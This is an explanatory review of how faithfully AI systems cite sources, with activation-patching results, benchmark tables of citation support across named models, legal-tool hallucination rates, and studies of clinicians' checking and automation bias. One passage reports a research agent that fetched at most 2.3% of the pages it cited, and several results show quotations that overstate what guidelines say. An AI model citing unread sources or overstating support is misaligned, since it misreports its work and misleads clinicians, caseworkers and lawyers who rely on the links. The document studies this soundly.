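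Abbas and colleagues also tried to catch answers from memory by using programs to check whether the passages supported them, but the programs did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues suggest this is because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its memory. That explains ordinary use well, since memory and passage usually agree there, but it doesn't fit their test very well, because the edits had removed the remembered year from every passage. A person comparing the dates would have rejected those claims, so the result partly shows that the programs were bad at comparing dates.

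Another approach is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a question for which removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. The method counts a change of wording as influence and sets the threshold so that about half the documents pass. The example therefore illustrates the method but doesn't show how common the problem is. Removal also gives misleading results when documents agree. If a letter and an email in a file give the same leaving date, removing the letter leaves the answer unchanged, even if the system took the date from the letter.

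### Inside one model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, from one run into the other, one location at a time. This technique is called activation patching. If copying a set of numbers makes the model cite in the run where it otherwise wouldn't, those numbers help to produce citations.

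Let L be the model's preference for an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. The effect of a patch is

score = (L_patched − L_irrelevant) / (L_relevant − L_irrelevant)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the citation.

Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could switch citing on or off, even though the question is identical in both runs. The model apparently marks a name that appears in both the document and the question, and later layers combine this mark with other signals. Many components contribute to citing. Disrupting a single one could remove over 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single one typically brought back only 10–30%.

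The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences on whether the model cited a document, although they should matter a great deal if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components that promote citation by a factor of 1.2, they recovered over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing and answering seem to be at least partly separate processes, which would also explain why the model in Khan and Bhuyan's test could keep its answer and switch its citation to the cartoon.

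This evidence comes from one small model answering simple questions, mostly with one document. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell whether it used the document or its memory. If larger models also rely on matching names, benefit files could be difficult for them, since the claimant's name is on almost every page.

### The argument that origin doesn't matter

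Someone could accept all of these results and still see no problem:

1. An evidence link exists so that someone can test the claim.
2. Testing a claim takes only the claim and the source.
3. Therefore, it doesn't matter where the claim came from.

Much good professional work fits this argument. An experienced lawyer often remembers a rule, writes it down and then finds the decision that establishes it. The judge who reads the brief checks the decision and has no reason to ask which came first. Similarly, the LLM judge that Zhang and colleagues used for clinical claims needed only the question, the claim and the quotation to reach a verdict.

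Abbas and colleagues disagree. They argue that a passage supports a claim only if the claim came from it. This seems wrong for the employer's letter, which is good evidence of the leaving date because the employer knew when she left, whether or not the AI system read the letter. But their concern is reasonable when there are many sources to choose from, because someone who searches thousands of web pages for one that agrees with a false claim will often find it. Support found by searching for agreement is therefore weaker than support found in a neutral search.

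To test a claim, the reader needs to know what other evidence exists as well as what the cited source says. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that early findings influence what an agent searches for next and when it stops, so a report with correct citations can rest on an unrepresentative sample of documents. *CITECHOICE* (2026) found that when several documents contained the same evidence, presenting it in a structured format instead of prose affected which of them the model cited.

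Even when a system cites the real basis of its claim, it may have missed contrary evidence. It can read three one-sided documents, base its claim on them and cite all three. To check for missing evidence, the reader needs a list of what the system searched and read, and sometimes needs to do their own search.

The premise that links exist only for testing claims is weaker, because developers also want to know why a system went wrong. Worledge and colleagues note that finding a source that contradicts an output does little to explain why the model produced that output or how to correct it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies systems in which several AI agents search and write a report together. It traces each unsupported claim to the agent that introduced the error, and the method's developers used the results to improve the citations substantially.

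Other people want to predict what the system will do next. Suppose an agency replaces last year's regulation with a new one in its document index. A system that reads the regulation will state the new earnings limit, while one that answers from memory may state the old limit and link to the new regulation. A caseworker who opens the link will see the mismatch. But a manager may have checked fifty answers before the change, found them all supported and told staff they could stop checking. The manager was relying on the process that produced the answers, but the checks established only that the cited sources supported them.

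A clinician may similarly want to know which facts about a patient would change a recommendation, but asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam benchmark and asked them to name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed the named concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. In a case about a newborn, one model named both the baby's unusual facial features and her heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed the answer.

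The model may still have used the other 76.7%, because when two findings point to the same diagnosis, a model can use both and still give the same answer if one is missing. That may be why correct answers changed less often than wrong ones. Some of the changes could also be due to chance, since the models gave the same answer in only 73–96% of repeated runs of the same question. Still, a clinician shouldn't treat a model's stated reasons as a guide to how it will handle the next patient.

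### Two caseworkers

Under a hypothetical benefit scheme, people must claim within three months of leaving work. A claimant left work on 31 March and applied on 20 July. Anna, a caseworker, reads the employer's letter, compares the dates and refuses the claim. In an identical case, her colleague Ben sees the claimant's address, decides that people from that estate are dishonest, searches the file for a reason to refuse and finds that the application was late. Both send the same refusal, with links to the letter and the regulation.

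If the rule has no exceptions, both refusals are correct, and the claimant can check the date and the deadline. Ben should not be doing this job, but his motive did not change the result, because a fair caseworker would have refused her too.

Now suppose the rule lets caseworkers accept a late claim for a good reason, and the claimant spent June in hospital. The application is still late, but lateness alone no longer decides the outcome. Anna weighs the hospital stay against the delay and might decide either way. Ben refuses because of the address. If his letter says only that she applied late, the claimant can confirm every statement in it without learning why she was refused. The difference between Anna and Ben shows only when Ben accepts a claim from someone on another street with the same dates and the same hospital stay.

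Ben's citation is faithful because he did take the leaving date from the employer's letter. But faithful citation concerns the basis of a single claim, and his prejudice affected the decision. An agency that suspects an AI system of behaving like Ben should therefore change only the address in a large number of test files and compare the outcomes. This test works in the same way as changing a year in a passage, and it is much easier to do with software than with a caseworker.

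For a claim about a rule or a fact in the record, it is enough that the cited source supports the claim, as long as someone checks the claim against the source before acting and the claim leaves no room for discretion. Also requiring proof that the model based the claim on that source would add little, and nobody can reliably provide such proof yet. When Abbas and colleagues used their best signal to flag answers that models gave from memory, more than half of the flags were wrong for every model.

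The true cause of an AI-generated claim matters when the stated reason could support more than one outcome, or when people will act on answers they haven't checked. It also matters when someone suspects discrimination, when developers need to fix an error, and when the law requires an agency to give the reasons it actually acted on.

### Feature attributions

Developers sometimes explain a score with feature attributions, which divide the score among the program's inputs. If a program gives a patient a 0.82 probability of returning to hospital, an attribution method might start from an average risk of 0.30 and add 0.32 for three admissions in the past year, 0.15 for age and 0.05 for kidney function. Another method might divide the same score differently, because methods vary in where they start and how they share credit between related inputs.

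These numbers estimate what caused the score. They are not a source or a quotation, because they provide no independent evidence that the patient is at high risk and there is no original text to compare them with. The chart can confirm that the patient had three admissions, but only data on similar patients can show whether three admissions justify adding 0.32. If a benefit agency's fraud score reflected Ben's prejudice, a feature attribution might show that the claimant's address added 0.20. That would help her challenge the score, but it would not be a reason to suspect her of fraud.

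## How often the citations of current systems hold up

Researchers have measured citation support in most detail for medical questions, partly because clinical guidelines are public and anyone can compare an answer with them. Published rates of full support range from 8% to 93%. Much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things.

### An early medical test

Stanford HAI described one of the first large tests in February 2024. Its researchers built SourceCheckup, software that generates medical questions, splits each AI answer into statements and checks each one against the sources the answer cites. They ran five models on 1,200 questions, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. A statement passed if any source cited in the answer supported it.

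The best system, GPT-4 with web search, left about 30% of its statements without support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The other four models often gave web addresses that did not work. As few as 10% of the answers from Google's Gemini Pro were fully supported. Some sources contradicted the claims they were cited for. For example, one answer from GPT-4 with search included the claim that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the cited source had found no support for that assumption.

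How well citations supported the answers also depended on the type of question. Support was best for questions drawn from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages and from UpToDate, a reference work for physicians. It was worst for questions from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. Only 30% of GPT-4's answers to those questions were fully supported.

Developers have since replaced all five models, so these rates are out of date. But working links still sometimes lead to sources that don't support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, argues that displayed citations often show at most that a source exists.

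### Fourteen models and four guidelines

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran a more demanding test with the clinical system that prompts models for a verbatim quotation after every claim. They picked 74 subsections of the four heart and diabetes guidelines and had a model write three questions from each, 222 in all. One question was factual, one described a patient, and one was about how to discuss the subject with a patient. A single model chose the guideline sections for each question, and all fourteen models received the same text, so any differences between them came from how they wrote and quoted. They told the models to answer in two or three short sentences.

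Software and an LLM judge checked whether each claim had a citation, whether at least one of its quotations appeared in the cited section, whether those quotations supported at least part of the claim, and whether they supported all of it. Every figure in the table is a percentage of all the claims the model made. The last two columns come from follow-up experiments.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after a second search | Full support with a revised instruction |
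|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
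| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

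Three small models often failed to attach a verbatim quotation to their claims. The other eleven did so for at least 90% of their claims, and most of their failures came at the last check, which tested whether the quotations fully supported the claim. Claude Opus 5 gave verbatim quotations for 645 of its 658 claims (98.0%), but the quotations fully supported only 244 of the 658 (37.1%). GPT-5.4 made 536 claims, of which 405 (75.6%) had full support. Across all fourteen models, the judge found that quotations contradicted only 2 of 7,049 claims.

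GPT-5 mini, a small model, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 and much better than Opus 5. A hospital therefore can't judge from the size of a system's model how well the system cites.

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences contain more to support. More than half of the Opus 5 claims with verbatim quotations ran to 35 words or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4. But Opus 5 also did worse on claims of similar length. Among claims under 25 words, 59.3% of Opus 5's were fully supported, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's. Among claims of 35 words or more, the rates were 28.1% and 72.1%. If Opus 5 had kept its success rate at each length but written GPT-5.4's mix of short and long claims, its overall rate for claims with verbatim quotations would have risen from 37.8% to about 45%. GPT-5.4's rate was 76.9%, so length explains less than a fifth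 of the gap.

### Searching the same sections again

The missing evidence was usually in text that the model had already read, as with the starting week for aspirin. In the second search, Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to look for this evidence in that text whenever a partially supported claim contained an unsupported addition. Software confirmed that any passage DeepSeek copied was in the guideline.

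For Opus 5, this search found a supporting passage for 316 of 345 such claims. Together with the 244 that already had full support, that makes 560 of 658, or 85.1%. GPT-5.4's share rose to 92.7%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6. The guidelines supported most of Opus 5's claims, but its quotations were often too short to show this. A clinician who has only the short quotation still can't fully verify the claim.

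The published counts also show what happened to the 98 Opus 5 claims that remained:

- 54 overstated their quotation, for example by turning an option into a recommendation.
- 29 contained an addition for which the search found no passage.
- 13 had no verbatim quotation.
- 2 had a quotation that supported no part of the claim.

The overstatements deserve the most attention, since a clinician who trusts one may treat a patient the guideline doesn't cover. The 85.1% figure could be too low, because the second search covered only additions, and some overstatements may have had support elsewhere in the guideline. It could also be too high, because software checked that each recovered passage existed, but no second judge checked that it supported the claim.

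The revised instruction, which asked models to support every point of a claim instead of giving a short quotation, raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.6 Flash barely changed. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it attached verbatim quotations to even fewer claims than before. The scores therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model, and rewriting one sentence can raise them substantially. Even with the revised instruction, almost half of Opus 5's claims lacked full support.

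### How far to trust these rates

The main results come from one run. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test twice, and Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in the repeats, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%. Both models scored lower in the main run than in either repeat.

The choice of judge matters more. Among claims with verbatim quotations, the main judge rated 37.8% of Opus 5's as fully supported, while Grok 4.3 rated 29.6% as fully supported. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 76.9% and 64.1%. GPT-5.4 scored well above Opus 5 under both judges, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than either model's exact rate.

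The setting also favoured the models, because a model had written the questions from the guidelines, so every question had an answer in them. The selection step found the exact subsection behind the question about 92% of the time, and sometimes a different section would have served equally well. A clinician may ask something that none of the four guidelines covers, and the system would have to report the gap or search other sources. Two clinical professionals approved nearly all of an earlier set of 135 questions, but a question can be reasonable without being one that anyone needed answered.

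The rates also do not measure whether the claims were correct, so the 37.1% for Opus 5 does not mean that 63% of its medical claims were false.

### Answers from the medical literature

Answering many clinical questions requires research papers as well as guidelines. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) presents a system that retrieves abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and asks a model to write an answer with citations. The paper tests four models on 500 questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with lists of relevant documents. A natural language inference program then judged each sentence in the answers against each abstract it cited.

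When the models received three or five abstracts, only 27–41% of these pairs passed. The rate fell as the researchers supplied more abstracts, up to fifteen. When they skipped the search and gave the models the documents that BioASQ lists as relevant, the answers improved, but the citations did not improve much. Better search would therefore not solve most of the problem. This fits the results on guidelines, where models given the right text still chose poor quotations.

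The percentages are hard to compare because Ma and colleagues counted citations, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted claims. If a sentence cites three abstracts and only one fully supports it, the citation rate is 33%, even though the claim is fully supported.

GPT-4 supported about 70% of its statements in 2024 and Opus 5 supported 37% in 2026, but the newer test was stricter, so the lower figure doesn't show that models became worse. SourceCheckup, the 2024 test, counted a statement as supported if any web page cited in the answer supported it, while the newer test considered only the words quoted for that statement. The most comparable newer figures are those after the second search, which range from 82% to 93% for the eleven stronger models. These suggest that models improved, but the newer questions were also easier to answer from the text supplied, so the size of the improvement is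 unclear.

### Questions that physicians really asked

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that working physicians asked OpenEvidence, an AI system for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. For each question, physicians in the matching specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and the three general models could search the web.

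The 149 physicians said which answer was more accurate, more useful, more complete, easier to verify and based on more authoritative sources. For each system and each quality, the researchers calculated

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence had positive scores on all five measures, and none of the general models did. OpenEvidence's highest score was 38.8 percentage points, for source quality, and it scored 24.7 for accuracy.

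These preferences don't measure how many claims had support, because a physician can prefer one answer's sources even if both answers contain unsupported claims. The main analysis also used only physicians who saw the answers without their citations. They had to judge source quality and ease of verification from text that might name a guideline but gave them no sources to open. About a third of the participants were assigned to see the citations too, and their preferences were broadly similar. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which leaves little time to read the sources behind two answers.

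The physicians also disagreed about what is easy to verify. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09 for verifiability and between 0.23 and 0.38 for the other qualities. OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account. However, Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings. They also discuss an earlier comparison, with twelve physicians from one institution, in which general tools did better than specialised ones.

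The study is reasonable evidence that these physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but weak evidence about its citations. The published questions may prove more useful than the ranking, because other researchers can now check answers to them claim by claim.

### Legal research tools

The best-known figures for law come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), which tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. Some vendors had advertised that retrieval eliminated or avoided hallucinations, or had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The researchers registered their design before collecting results, which made it harder to pick favourable ones afterwards. They found that Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis), Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI (both Thomson Reuters) each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, the general-purpose chatbot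 used for comparison, hallucinated more often, so retrieval had reduced the problem but not eliminated it as those vendors had claimed.

A lawyer needs to know what kinds of error make up the 17% to 33% range, which doesn't separate fake cases and quotations from misstatements of what real cases hold. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that courts readily recognise the fakes, and it treats the misstatements as trickier. In the tenancy example, a database search shows within seconds if a decision doesn't exist. If the decision exists but concerned a tenant with a broken lift, the lawyer has to read it and then decide whether the court's reasoning extends to heating.

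The range also describes products as they were in 2024, though UNC Law Library was still citing it in June 2026 as the rate at which legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate. It is good evidence that retrieval alone did not eliminate hallucinations then, but not of how often a tool fails today.

Court records can't supply a newer rate because they show only the errors that someone caught and a court wrote about, and they don't count the AI-written citations that were sound. A law firm that wants a current figure could test its tool on questions whose answers its lawyers already know. It should separately count non-existent authorities, real authorities that don't support the claim, and statements with no citation, since each takes a different amount of work to catch.

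### Summaries of case records

None of these rates comes from a patient's chart, a benefit file or a court file. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the medical version of the task, verifying facts in AI-written clinical text against the patient's electronic health record. A good score on guideline questions poorly predicts how well a system will do this.

Documents in a case record can contradict each other because nobody edits them for consistency, as guideline authors try to do with their recommendations. If a claimant's application form dates an event 3 March and her employer's letter dates it 31 March, a summary that gives either date can link to a passage that fully supports it. A scorer who checks only the linked passage would pass either summary. Someone has to compare the documents to find the conflict, and the summary should report it.

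Omissions also matter more. A clinician who asks about aspirin has chosen the question, but a clinician who reads a summary relies on the system to decide what is important. A test of summaries therefore needs two measures:

support = claims in the summary that the record establishes / all claims in the summary

coverage = important facts in the record that the summary includes / all important facts in the record

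A summary with ten accurate claims has perfect support even if it leaves out a penicillin allergy. The second measure would detect the omission, but it takes more work because a trained person has to read the whole record and decide which facts matter to the summary's reader. A surgeon and a benefits caseworker would need different facts from the same chart.

### From single claims to whole answers

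People usually act on a whole answer or summary, which may contain many claims. Suppose each claim has the same probability p of full support, and whether one claim has support tells us nothing about the others. An answer with n claims then has full support throughout with probability

P(all n claims supported) = pⁿ

If each of an answer's ten claims independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. About two in three such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

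| Support per claim | 3 claims | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 42% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In the guideline test, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.4 claims per answer, and 75.6% of its claims were supported. By the formula, every claim would be supported in about half of its answers. Opus 5 averaged three claims per answer, with 37.1% supported, which gives about 5% of answers fully supported. These answers were very short, and a discharge summary or a legal memo could easily contain twenty claims.

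The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true. If each answer makes ten claims and 90% of all claims are supported, the share of fully supported answers could be anywhere from 0%, if every answer contains one unsupported claim, to 90%, if all the unsupported claims fall in the same tenth of the answers.

Errors tend to cluster because one mistake can affect several claims in the same answer. If a system retrieves last year's regulation, every claim it makes about the current rule can be wrong. If it misreads the date a claimant stopped work, it may also get the deadline, the final month's pay and the length of the delay wrong. Citation placement can also affect several claims at once. Zhang and colleagues show an answer in which GPT-4.1 mini placed all five citations after the last sentence, leaving the earlier claims with none of their own. This was common enough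 to affect the model's overall score: 49.6% of its claims had a citation when each citation counted only for the nearest preceding claim, compared with 83.5% when each could count for the nearest three.

Some questions are also harder than others, as the Reddit questions were for GPT-4. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with 99% of claims supported, and half are hard, with 81%. The average is still 90%, but the share of ten-claim answers with full support is (0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰)/2, or 51%, instead of the 35% expected if every claim had a 90% chance of support. The SourceCheckup results fit this pattern, since just over half of GPT-4's answers had full support although only about 70% of its statements did. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, a typical answer would need fewer than two statements to reach that share, and only 17% of five-statement answers would have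 full support.

Because bad links cluster, finding one is a reason to distrust the rest of the answer. A caseworker who finds the wrong leaving date in a summary should check everything else in it, starting with whatever depends on that date.

Clustering also makes an audit less informative than its size suggests. If an auditor checks N claims, taking m from each answer, and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer, the sample is worth roughly

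N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent claims. Feng and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by resampling whole questions when they calculated their margins of error. Suppose a benefits manager checks all ten claims in each of 20 summaries, and ρ is 0.3. Those 200 claims are worth about 54 independent ones. Checking two randomly chosen claims in each of 100 summaries would be worth about 154 and would give a better estimate of the rate per claim. To learn how many summaries are free of unsupported claims, though, the manager still has to check some of them from beginning to end.

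## What checking costs people and how well they do it

An evidence link can prevent a mistake only if someone reads the source. Reading takes time and training, and people often skip it. Even people who read the source sometimes accept it when it doesn't establish the claim.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a lawyer wants to check whether a cited decision lets a tenant withhold rent while the heating is broken. The minutes in this table are invented, but they illustrate which parts of the check take the most time.

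| Step | Minutes | Access she needs | Expertise she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the source | 1 | A database that holds the decision, perhaps by subscription | Very little |
| Find the passage | 3 | Searchable text, not a scan | Enough to guess the court's wording |
| Read its context | 5 | The whole decision | Enough to notice an exception or a dissent |
| Judge support | 5 | The claim and the passage | Enough to tell what the court decided from what it merely remarked |
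| Look for contrary material | 20 | A search tool that covers later decisions | Enough to know where an overruling decision would appear |

The full check takes 34 minutes, more than half of which is spent searching for contrary material. An assistant could open the decision and find the passage, but a lawyer has to judge whether it supports the claim. A caseworker checking a leaving date already has the employer's letter in the file, so she might finish everything in a minute or two except the search for contrary material, which means reading the rest of the file.

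A verbatim quotation beside the claim saves the lawyer the four minutes it takes to open the source and find the passage. If she only compares the quotation with the claim, she spends five minutes instead of 34, but she doesn't read the context or search for contrary material.

### How often people look

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page with links to sources. Participants clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to those pages.

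The researchers counted only the next page each person visited, and only the first three links. They collected the summaries in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. The figure would probably be low even without these limitations. But someone who wants to know when a film came out has little reason to click, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a clinician would click before prescribing a drug.

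Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and asked each to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. Participants saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations were either web pages that a search engine had matched to the answer or random pages from other people's questions. Participants checked citations for 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. The study counted a citation as checked if the participant held the mouse over it to see its web address, but the address alone can't establish whether the page supports the answer.

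Readers can't assume that an AI system has opened the pages it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 fetched at most 2.3% of the pages it cited, although its search results may have contained some of their text.

### What citations do to trust

Ding's participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

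Random citations seem to affect ratings only when people don't check them. When people checked an answer's random citations, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who checked citations also gave lower ratings in general, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

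Higher trust helps only if the answers deserve it. Carl and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, report both trust and correctness. In a randomised evaluation, thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a system that retrieves guideline text and shows references with previews of the source. They assessed answers to ten cancer cases:

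| Measure | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiability of sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot for trust, but it gave better recommendations as well as better references, so the evaluation can't show how much of the preference came from the source previews. To find out, researchers would need to show clinicians the same answers with and without previews. They would also need to measure the clinicians' own decisions, because the 73% describes only UroBot's recommendations.

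### What physicians do with a citation

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured physicians' decisions in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a retrieval system built for the study. They had to rate whether each cited text supported CORA's answer before they could change their own. Software highlighted the relevant sentences.

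When people reconsidered their answers with CORA, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

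| Who was right | What the physician should do | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Switch to CORA's answer | Did so in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) | Did so in 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician | Keep her own answer | Did so in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) | Did so in 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they usually gave up their own correct answer. This finding rests on only 48 decisions, and it doesn't show that the citations caused them to switch. Physicians who are unsure of their answers may be more willing both to see support in a text and to change their minds. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations.

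A mistaken or outdated passage can support a wrong answer, although Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. Some physicians may therefore have correctly judged that a passage supported CORA's answer and still ended up with the wrong answer.

The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have done better by copying CORA's answer every time. They would have scored 94% if they had given the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it. They fell short of that mostly because they did not adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 cases. In another 17, they abandoned a right answer when CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues call abandoning a right answer the more dangerous error, but either error would give the patient the wrong care.

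The physicians also worked fast. The session was expected to take 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes per question to answer alone, read the sources, rate them and decide again.

### Over-reliance without citations

People can over-rely on an automated system's output, a tendency called automation bias, even when the output has no citations. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of this bias, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the result. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which for one group contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted them. The group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic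 reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the suggestions.

An older experiment shows a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

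The radiologists had the evidence, the mammogram, in front of them throughout. If these results carry over to text, putting a source beside a claim will not be enough to make people judge the claim independently.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their main example, a maze, finding a route can take a long time, but checking one an AI has drawn takes seconds. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the person rejects it and solves the maze alone.

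Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's accuracy when working alone. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem herself, their joint accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × h

Even a poor AI can help someone who verifies its answers perfectly. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

Fok and Weld also list 29 results from experiments on AI explanations. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and its stated confidence. These results support the argument, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing how the experiments had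 turned out.

An extracted passage can be enough to answer a factual question if the source is trusted. A sentence from a reliable biography settles where Einstein was born, and a line from an employer's letter can settle what leaving date the employer gave. Highlighted phrases from a film review don't settle whether the review is positive, because that depends on the whole review. Many court decisions also have to be read as a whole, because a quoted passage may describe an argument that the judge goes on to reject.

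Zhang and colleagues intended verbatim quotations to let clinicians verify an answer without opening other documents. This saves time when the quotation covers the whole claim. But the quotations did not fully cover most of Claude Opus 5's claims, so a careful clinician would notice the gap and have to open the guideline anyway.

Chanda's experiment is a harder test of Fok and Weld's argument. The physicians saw highlighted source text and still did worse than CORA alone. Fok and Weld could reply that many of those texts matched the topic without establishing the answer, so they did not make verification easy. That is plausible, but the argument cannot be refuted if people decide whether an explanation allowed verification only after seeing whether it helped. A fair test would first measure how quickly and accurately people can judge each quotation, then predict which quotations will improve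 decisions.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a link is worth the cost when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the claim is wrong, d is the probability that the check detects the error, L is the loss if nobody catches the error, and c is the cost of checking.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A caseworker's time costs £30 an hour, and she needs three minutes to check a leaving date, so the cost of a check, c, is £1.50. A wrong date costs the claimant and the agency £200 between them, and the check detects 80% of wrong dates. If 5% of dates are wrong, a check saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × £200 = £8, which is more than it costs, so she should check. Checking costs more than it saves when fewer than about 0.9% of dates are wrong.

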